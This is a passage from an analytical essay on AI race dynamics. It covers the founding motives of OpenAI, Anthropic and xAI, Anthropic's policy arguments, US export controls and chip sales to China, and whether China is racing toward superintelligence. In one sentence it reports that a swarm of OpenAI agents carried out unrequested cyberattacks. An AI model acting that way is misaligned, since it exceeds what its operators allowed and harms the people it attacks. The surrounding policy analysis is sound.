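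AI capabilities are also much harder to count than missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) cites the engineer Missy Cummings's warning that a country could easily fake an advance in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that does not work. Khrushchev could bluff about his missiles for roughly four years before satellites exposed him. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show how capable the models inside are. Rendall and colleagues add that even scientific tests of AI systems are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are supposed to. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was behind the other.

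Coming second may also matter more with superintelligence than it did with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States and eventually became just as safe from attack, because a country needs only enough weapons to retaliate in order to deter one. American leaders found surprisingly little use for their monopoly while it lasted. If superintelligence could give its first owner a permanent advantage, a late start would be far more dangerous than it was for the Soviet Union, and fear would be a stronger reason to race. Otherwise, the nuclear precedent is fairly reassuring.

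Finally, a nuclear test is clear evidence that a state has the bomb. American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet test within days, and the United States then knew that the Soviet Union had one. AI has so far improved through a long series of releases, none of which clearly marks the point where it becomes dangerous. This gives rivals time to catch up and to negotiate, but no obvious moment to do so. It also makes them less likely to find evidence as reassuring as the Strasbourg papers, which showed that Germany was not close to a bomb, because an AI rival that is behind this year could be ahead the next.

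## How AI companies use fear of a rival's victory to justify building, and how rivals read it

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he wrote that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation. In December they and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit.

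This exchange is public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. The emails from the lawsuit are better evidence of motive than a company's public statements, since the founders were mostly trying to persuade each other. But Musk and OpenAI each publicised the emails that helped their case, so the record is selective.

### From fear of Google to fear of each other

In a February 2016 email about salaries, Musk told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that a DeepMind win would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", but he offered no evidence that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, wanted to rule the world. He concluded that OpenAI should pay whatever it took to hire the best people, which is the step from fear to racing that the theory describes.

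At first, OpenAI's founders said publicly that they would spread AI widely so that nobody could monopolise it. But in January 2016 the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right policy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

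By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they needed billions of dollars for computers, which a non-profit was unlikely to raise, so they discussed setting up a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. That September two other founders, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him of his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" and said they shared it. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. In the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

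Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that he did not want to control the final AGI. They objected to his having the power at all, without accusing him of lying. Their objection reflects the republican view of domination, and a promise could not meet it. Musk answered that he had had enough, and he left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Around that time he was arguing that OpenAI could compete with Google only by attaching itself to his car company, Tesla.

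The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk testified that OpenAI grew out of an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about machines. The court also heard extracts from the diary of Brockman, whose stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion by the time he testified. In 2017 he had written about the chance to get out from under Musk and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

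The jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle what any of the founders wanted. The diary does not show that they were faking their fear, either. Brockman could have feared a dictatorship and also hoped for a billion dollars. Getting away from Musk served both purposes, so we cannot infer from that decision which mattered more.

### A promise to stop, and two more companies

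In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter that addressed the danger of a race. It said that if another project that shared OpenAI's values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

The promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a qualifying rival makes more sense for a group that fears a bad winner than for one that wants to win. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it has never announced one that does. Anthropic looks like the obvious candidate, since former OpenAI employees founded it and it describes its purpose in similar terms. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that another year or two of progress at the current rate would probably produce "powerful AI".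 OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic. Perhaps OpenAI's leaders doubt Amodei's timetable or Anthropic's values, and the charter allows either excuse.

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that he thought the danger from AI depended heavily on who built it and how, so a careful company could reduce the risk from its competitors' models as well as its own. It would publish safety techniques for others to copy, and other companies would have to match its standards to attract good staff. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and says it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

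On this account, Anthropic began mainly from fear of carelessness, and only later put so much weight on the risk of domination by a rival state. It also needed investors, and in April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told them the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The dominance camp describes the winner of the race in roughly the same way, but Anthropic was presenting that lead as a business opportunity.

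Musk founded xAI in March 2023. In the same month he signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause the training of more powerful models for six months. He said in April that Google and OpenAI, by then backed by Microsoft, dominated the field and were training AI to be politically correct, which he regarded as teaching it to lie. He would offer a third choice that sought the truth. (xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026.)

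Distrust of DeepMind helped create OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI helped create Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's rise as a strong competitor should have reassured a founder who wanted only to prevent a Google monopoly, but Musk treated OpenAI as a new threat. That may have been reasonable, but, like General Groves's remark about the Soviets, it makes it hard to test whether fear drives the race.

### The argument that democracies must lead

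Anthropic makes the fullest argument of any AI company for staying ahead of a foreign rival. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared in a data centre in about 2027. One of his worries was that whoever controlled it might come to dominate the world. He listed the Chinese Communist Party first among the groups that might do this, and also included democracies with advanced AI and, with some awkwardness, AI companies.

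Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, proposes policies based on this fear. Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers but too few advanced chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese models have nevertheless stayed only several months behind, for two reasons. Chinese companies smuggle American chips or rent them in data centres abroad, and they use thousands of fake accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic thinks the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both.

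The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has a long lead, democracies set the rules for AI, and American strength deters aggression. In the other, China is almost level with the United States. It uses AI to automate repression, its hackers get into critical infrastructure around the world, and its cheap models and data centres spread through poorer countries.

Anthropic also argues that a close race would be bad for safety, because American and Chinese companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei had made a similar argument in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, when the host asked how someone who had warned about races could support controls on chip exports. He replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about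 the two countries being equally matched.

This argument has some force, because companies do behave differently when a competitor is close behind, but it covers only the side that is ahead. In the rocket experiment, the players with a small lead were often the dangerous ones, which supports Anthropic's dislike of a close race. But China, unlike the players in the experiment, could respond to a growing gap by sabotaging the leader or starting a war elsewhere.

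Anthropic objects to calling the competition a race because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. Five months before it made this objection, its head of national security policy, Chhabra (2025), told a Senate committee about "the race to develop the most powerful and capable AI systems". In a contest without a finish, a country that comes second can recover, so the case for urgency is weaker. But Amodei does not seem to think recovery would be easy. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

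His remedy in June was a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries and defend each other with AI. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally all of them would. One standard is to reject AI-powered repression, so the Chinese Communist Party could easily read the invitation as a demand to give up the means by which it stays in power.

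### Slowing down while holding China back

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and a limit on the rate of improvement. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

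In the same essay, Amodei asks the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage that connects this request to slowing down. Amodei thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If they slow by more, Chinese projects could overtake them and would then be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

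Simple arithmetic shows why he wants both. The table gives the time Chinese developers would take to catch up if they kept going at full speed while American developers slowed down. The American lead is measured in months of progress at full speed.

| American lead | Americans slow by a quarter | Americans slow by half |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 years | 1 year |
| 12 months | 4 years | 2 years |
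| 24 months | 8 years | 4 years |

A longer lead therefore allows a longer or deeper slowdown. If a chip shortage also slowed China by a quarter, the US could go a quarter slower indefinitely without losing any of its lead. To Washington, denying chips to China looks like a way to make caution possible. But this calculation leaves out how China might react to being held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum found the same omission in the general argument for racing.

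Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei never explains how a lead in AI becomes military domination. Turning an AI model into a fleet of drones takes minerals, factories and trained soldiers, and China is strong in manufacturing. Bauschard is less fair when he says Amodei assumes that Chinese developers will control their AI. Amodei writes that they might lose control of their systems, and that if they did not, they could use them to dominate others.

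### How Beijing read it

China's government replied to Amodei's essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI (Associated Press, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development*, 2026). The commerce ministry went further, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The ministry treated the essay as evidence of what the US government wanted, even though Amodei runs a private company and was asking that government to change its policy.

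An editorial in China's state-backed newspaper Global Times described Anthropic's call for safety as cover for a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back China's AI and shut China out of decisions about global AI governance. The Straits Times quotes the editorial in *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

The Chinese experts in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) were just as critical but disagreed about the motive. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei accepts that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while openly hoping to widen the American lead. Amodei did write that his measures would slow China enough to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years, when he expects AI to matter most geopolitically. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Anthropic mainly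 wanted protection from cheap Chinese models.

Someone who thinks Amodei is describing an American plan has far more reason to fear American domination than someone who thinks he is protecting his profits. Neither reading is a reliable guide to what Chinese leaders privately believe, because China wants to buy the chips and its officials would have condemned the essay whether or not it frightened them.

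Chinese military researchers' reaction to DeepMind's AlphaGo is better evidence of sincere alarm, because they were writing for their own military. AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and China's Ke Jie in 2017. Xiao (2025), who is not the Tsinghua professor, found that the researchers read these victories as a display of American state power. DeepMind was a London laboratory, and its founders had reportedly made Google agree not to use its work for military purposes. The researchers were therefore wrong about DeepMind's intentions at the time, but less wrong about what would follow, since in 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

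What followed looks a good deal like a spiral. AlphaGo, a game-playing program from a company that had no wish to threaten China, helped convince Chinese officers that AI would change how wars are fought. The officers were also watching the Pentagon's own plans for AI. China's armed forces adopted "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout the military, as a goal, and in 2026 Anthropic cited it among its reasons why the United States must keep its lead.

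The same thing may be happening again, much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was extremely good at finding flaws in software. A Chinese security analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while "the other side" had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. A few weeks later Anthropic quoted this as a wake-up call, to argue for moving quickly to extend the American advantage. It also warned that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to get into American infrastructure. A Chinese official could make the same complaint about the United States, where a company did build such a model first.

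Anthropic wants a lead large enough that democracies can get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states, and thinks safety talks will go best from that position. The commitment problem gives the weaker side a reason to disagree, as it did for the Soviet Union over the Baruch Plan. A 2025 FP Analytics report, cited by Bauschard, warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became permanent.

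It is a spiral in Jervis's sense only if both sides mainly want security. Amodei does not think China's rulers do. He points to their surveillance of ethnic minorities in Xinjiang and their hacking of foreign governments. If he is right, firmness is the right policy. But repression at home is weak evidence of how a government will behave abroad, since a regime may watch its own people closely out of insecurity.

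### The best case for building anyway

The companies' strongest argument is that refusing to build AI would not stop anyone else. If someone is going to build it, the world may be better off with a careful developer among the leaders than without one. A leading company can study the newest models, show that a precaution is practical and speak to governments with some authority. For example, Amodei says that when recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

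He also admits the main difficulty, which is that a company has the most influence when it is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company wins and 10% if a careful one does. If only careless companies compete, the risk is 20%. If a careful company enters and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the risk falls to about 17%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry and raises both risks by a fifth, to 24% and 12%, the overall risk is 20% again. The risk would be lower if its rivals copied its precautions, and higher if it was less careful than it believed.

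The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each thought they would be safer hands than those already building AI, and they cannot all have been right about one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. Without an argument for that claim, the case for having Anthropic in front shows at most that it is better than its competitors, not that it is safe.

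In November Amodei used a separate argument to rule out a pause, writing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise has some value, but, as with OpenAI's charter, the company making the promise also judges whether the condition has been met.

### Fear, ambition or profit?

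In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the commercial race. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. In his newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote more bluntly that Amodei is very concerned, but not concerned enough to delay the share sale. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese AI researcher who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that a company whose technology seems to decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value.

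The share sale is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests, because a company that sincerely feared a Chinese victory would also want to raise as much money as it could for expensive computing power. Anthropic's policy proposals also fit both fear and commercial self-interest. Export controls would hurt both a feared enemy and a cheap competitor, and an agreement among the leading companies to slow down could protect the public or protect their positions. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* noted that the June essay, with its alliance of democracies, appeared in the same month as Anthropic's draft filing for the share sale, but that timing is consistent with either motive.

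Choices that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives than its public arguments. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based, and said this cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. In February 2026 it refused to let the American military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. A company that cared only about profit would probably have made neither choice, and one that cared only about American dominance would probably not have refused the military.

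Even so, the Race to the Top makes such choices harder to interpret. Amodei says good practices attract talented people and sometimes customers. To the extent that he is right, principled behaviour also benefits the company, so we can infer less about its motives from that behaviour.

If the export controls work, they may allow a better test of whether fear of China drives American AI companies. Amodei's stated reason for not slowing down further is that the American lead is too short. If the lead grew to 12 or 24 months, his argument would require a company driven by that fear to spend much of the extra time on caution. If the company kept going at full speed, fear of China would no longer explain its pace, though competition with other American companies or the money to be made might.

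Not everyone who works at these companies wants to race. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Someone who cared only about beating a rival would have had little reason to sign it. The signatories were a self-selected minority, and most of them do not decide what their companies build. But they asked for tools that would work across countries, as we would expect from people who think they are in a trust dilemma and would like to slow down if others did too. Less than two months later, Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call for slower development, so some of the people in charge at least say they want the same thing.

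Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes his public statement that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His post had 170 million views within a week, whereas Rotblat had to leave Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said nobody at the company yet had a plan for making superintelligence safe. He also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

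## What governments that fear falling behind in AI do

Governments have talked about racing for AI more consistently than they have acted on it. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Two years later Congress has not created one. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that China's government wanted AGI in order to dominate the United States. Mateusz repeats the criticism in an early 2025 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis and adds that such a programme might well provoke the Chinese effort it was supposed to beat.

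In Situational Awareness, a series of essays from June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner had already argued that the free world must prevail in this race. His main example of a technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 or 30 years more advanced than Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent AI researchers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead of 20 or 30.

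By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead would be worth only five years, and American developers are currently some months ahead of Chinese ones. Aschenbrenner supposes, however, that AI might improve so fast near the end that even a few months' lead would be decisive. He also expects that the leader could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, which Fearon doubts.

Aschenbrenner also regards a long lead as a safety measure. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its AI was under control, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. He calls the hope for a treaty "fanciful", because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also see how much it could gain by cheating.

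Aschenbrenner's argument closely follows the theory's path from fear to racing, but he did not think China was racing yet. He wrote about what would happen once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and recommended that the United States assume in advance that China would make a full effort, partly because American progress would be enough to alert Beijing. An American sprint would presumably alert it sooner. Rendall and colleagues object that he also assumed China would not start a preventive war as it fell behind. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

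Mateusz also questions whether a large advantage would be enough for the winner to dominate. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but still could not impose the governments it wanted. If superintelligence gave the United States a large but not decisive advantage over China, the race might end in a nuclear-style standoff that left both countries less safe than before.

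Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He therefore profits from the building boom he recommended, though someone who sincerely believed his argument would probably have made the same investments.

### What winning means in Washington

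President Joe Biden's administration acted on a fear close to Aschenbrenner's before he published it. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how officials who had worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing AI came to worry mostly about China getting to AGI first. Some of the people behind the controls had long been interested in these risks. Jason Matheny had studied threats to human survival at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra later became Anthropic's head of national security policy. By January 2025, Axios was reporting that Biden's senior staff brought every conversation about AI back to beating China.

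The Biden controls fit the theory fairly well, although they aimed more to slow China than to speed up America. The government's own spending was modest. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than 300 times the Pentagon's 2024 request.

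President Trump kept the language of a race but used it to mean an open-ended contest for customers. His administration's plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens by saying that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It proposes to remove regulations, approve data centres faster, buy more AI for the government and sell American AI abroad. Transformer quotes one of Trump's AI advisers, Sriram Krishnan, as saying that talk of AGI arriving soon is harmful and has more or less proved wrong. Another adviser, David Sacks, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack".

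In September 2026, Trump cited the race with China as a reason not to slow AI development. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that, the day after Amodei called for slower progress, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", a line he also posted in capital letters. Since he said the United States was already ahead, any fear he had was of losing that lead.

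His administration had been less single-minded. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, notes that in June the administration had used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks, because it feared that users could get around their safeguards against hacking. The same month, Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government review new models before release. Less than two weeks earlier, he had put off signing a similar order, saying it could make the United States less competitive with China, according to a news report reposted by Senator Banks's office (2026).

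### Selling chips to the rival

The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips fits much less well with a race. Developers use the H200 to train and run advanced models, so Biden's export controls had kept it out of China. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it, and in January 2026 the US government began considering applications case by case. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales of licensed H200-family chips to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October.

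U.S. officials do not seem to have been reluctant to sell AI chips to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff on them. Selling chips to a rival for revenue is hard to reconcile with racing to dominate it.

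Sacks defended the policy by arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. This makes sense in a contest for customers, and could also make sense as a way to keep a rival dependent for many years. But someone who expected superintelligence soon, and expected the first country to reach it to rule the others, would not risk selling chips to a rival. Rendall and colleagues reasonably count the sales as evidence that the US government has not consistently tried to race.

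China's response was just as odd for a country in a race, since it limited imports of the chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. Each company reportedly had American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. This restriction protected the market for Chinese chipmakers, and the companies did not lose all of that computing power because they could still use the chips in foreign data centres.

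Fear may have played a part in this too. A country that relies on American chips can be cut off by whoever is in the White House, and in 2025 China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in an earlier chip. The worry about supply soon looked justified. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China, without explaining why. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that the US government had issued new export rules the day before. It is too early to say whether Washington has returned to Biden's policy.

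### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and are not aiming for AGI. The official plans support him. China's most detailed AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI, most urgently to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this is a cautious phrase in a very long document. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through whole economies and did not make one country the permanent winner.

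Investment figures support the same conclusion. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI developers, plans to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four American companies will invest an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026, roughly nine times Alibaba's yearly amount.

But low spending may reflect a lack of means rather than a lack of interest. Chan says Chinese companies have too few advanced chips and much less access to capital. Beijing's use of the computers it already has is more informative. A government racing to build superintelligence would probably gather as many as possible into one project, and Transformer reports no concerted attempt to do this.

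Belfield suggested watching whether a rival's leading researchers stop publishing, as nuclear physicists did in the 1940s. By that test, China is not racing either. Its companies publish detailed technical reports and let anyone download many of their best models. This is weaker evidence than it would be from a leader, because companies that are behind have fewer secrets to protect and need users more.

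Some evidence suggests that China wants more from AI than industrial applications. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI, and a Reuters report that the authorities had told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States. The travel advice suggests that the government considers their work more sensitive than factory software. China's armed forces also want AI for both attack and defence.

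China does seem to be racing for independence from foreign chips. Chan describes that effort as "Manhattan Project-like", a phrase the American commission also used for AGI. The new Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, and Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. The chip effort alone doesn't show that China is seeking superintelligence, since robots and cheap medical software would also require those chips.

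The Chinese state was probably not racing to superintelligence as of late 2026, although some Chinese companies wanted to build it and the government was acquiring much of what it would need to join a race later. Nobody outside the leadership can be sure, because official plans may be misleading. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons while secretly expanding its own programme.

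### Did American companies invent the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, examined the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and means to use it for lasting dominance. He found the claim "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In an essay for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that the race to AGI is between American companies. Most of the experts who advise China's government doubt that AGI is near, and its leaders have not made AGI a national goal.

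Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors have also traced who spread the story of an AI race with China. In 2017, Altman warned American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official eventually decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for suggestions for its 2025 AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one about copyright.

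This resembles the missile gap, when the Air Force and its suppliers gained from an alarming estimate of Soviet strength. But an alarm can be correct even if some people benefit from it, so showing that this one is false would take evidence from China.

Some promoters of the story that America must beat China in AI also had little to gain from it financially. Several designers of the export controls came from research institutes, and the companies with the most money at stake disagreed about the controls. Nvidia lobbied against them because it wanted to sell to China, and said America would win by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic wanted them tightened. The story suited both sides, so commercial interest alone can't explain it. Perhaps people in Washington cite beating China because it is the most persuasive reason they can give for whatever they already want.

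Another reply is that American alarm began with China rather than in Silicon Valley, when China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely answers that the plan's target for the size of China's AI industry was 1 trillion yuan, only slightly above an ordinary market forecast for 2030. That would be a strangely modest goal for a government that expected AGI, which some forecasters think could more than double incomes in a single year. But a target from 2017 is very weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want now, after ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

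Aschenbrenner's reply is stronger. He compares China to Google, which seemed hopelessly behind when ChatGPT appeared but was competing seriously eighteen months later. If China could catch up that quickly, the United States might want to prepare even if China has not started racing. This argument is consistent with Ó hÉigeartaigh's main factual claim because it concerns what China could do, not what it is doing. The worry is reasonable, but there is little good evidence for politicians' claim that China is already racing.

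### Can the story make itself true?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is seeking a decisive strategic advantage, they have a reason to start the project that Americans accuse them of already having.

Chan says two rounds of American restrictions, those on Huawei under the first Trump administration and those of 2022 and 2023, pushed China's effort to make its own chips "into high gear". Nvidia had more than 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41%. The restrictions slowed Chinese AI developers in the short run, but Chan thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. China's ambition to make chips predates the restrictions. It founded its two largest chip foundries in the 1990s and 2000, and announced in 2014 that it wanted to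 be a world leader in chips by 2030.

American talk of dominance can also weaken the people in China who favour caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

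The more dangerous Chinese leaders think a race would be, the more American talk it would take to make them start a superintelligence project. In Katzke and Futerman's model, a government that thinks a race would be disastrous for everyone will hold back if it has even a little trust in its rival, and speeches alone would probably not reduce trust below that level. But if Chinese leaders thought a race less harmful, they would need far more trust to hold back, and an American president who keeps promising to win could easily convince them to race.

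Chinese leaders may also pay more attention to actions than to speeches. If so, the H200 sales could have somewhat reassured them, and the November halt could have alarmed them. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect" in which each new American restriction leads China to look for ways to put pressure on the United States, possibly over Taiwan.

The effect of the story is hard to separate from the effect of the technology. The Biden controls came out one month before ChatGPT. If China had then started a crash programme, either American hostility or American progress would have been enough to explain it. Aschenbrenner would say that impressive AI will eventually draw China into the race whatever Washington says. He may be right, but four years after ChatGPT, China had not clearly joined.

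### States that cannot win

Most governments have no realistic chance of building superintelligence before the United States or China, though they have at least as much reason to fear domination as those two countries do. Rather than racing all-out to catch up, they have tried four other responses, often several at once.

**Some governments build their own AI capacity.** The European Union is the largest example. *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told leaders in Dublin in November that Europe planned seven "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, at a cost of about €30 billion. She thought Europe would need at least €500 billion to become technologically independent overall. Later that month, the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed that Europe have 15% of the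 world's computing capacity by 2030.

Those plans are too small for a race to superintelligence. The gigafactories would cost about a twentieth of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026. They make more sense as insurance against an American or Chinese supplier cutting Europe off, and the envoy wanted to concentrate on manufacturing, health and robots. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have also put large sums into their own AI industries. The Middle East Institute describes each as trying to get ahead in the region, so their rivalry with each other may matter as much to them as the one between the superpowers.

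Some governments ally with a country that leads in AI. The Gulf states have money and cheap energy, but they need foreign chips. In January 2026 Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. The Emirati company G42 had already removed Chinese equipment from its data centres to satisfy the US government. An alliance like this protects a small country from falling behind, but the larger partner can cut off the chips at any time. Under Pettit's definition, the small country would still be dominated, though by a partner it chose.

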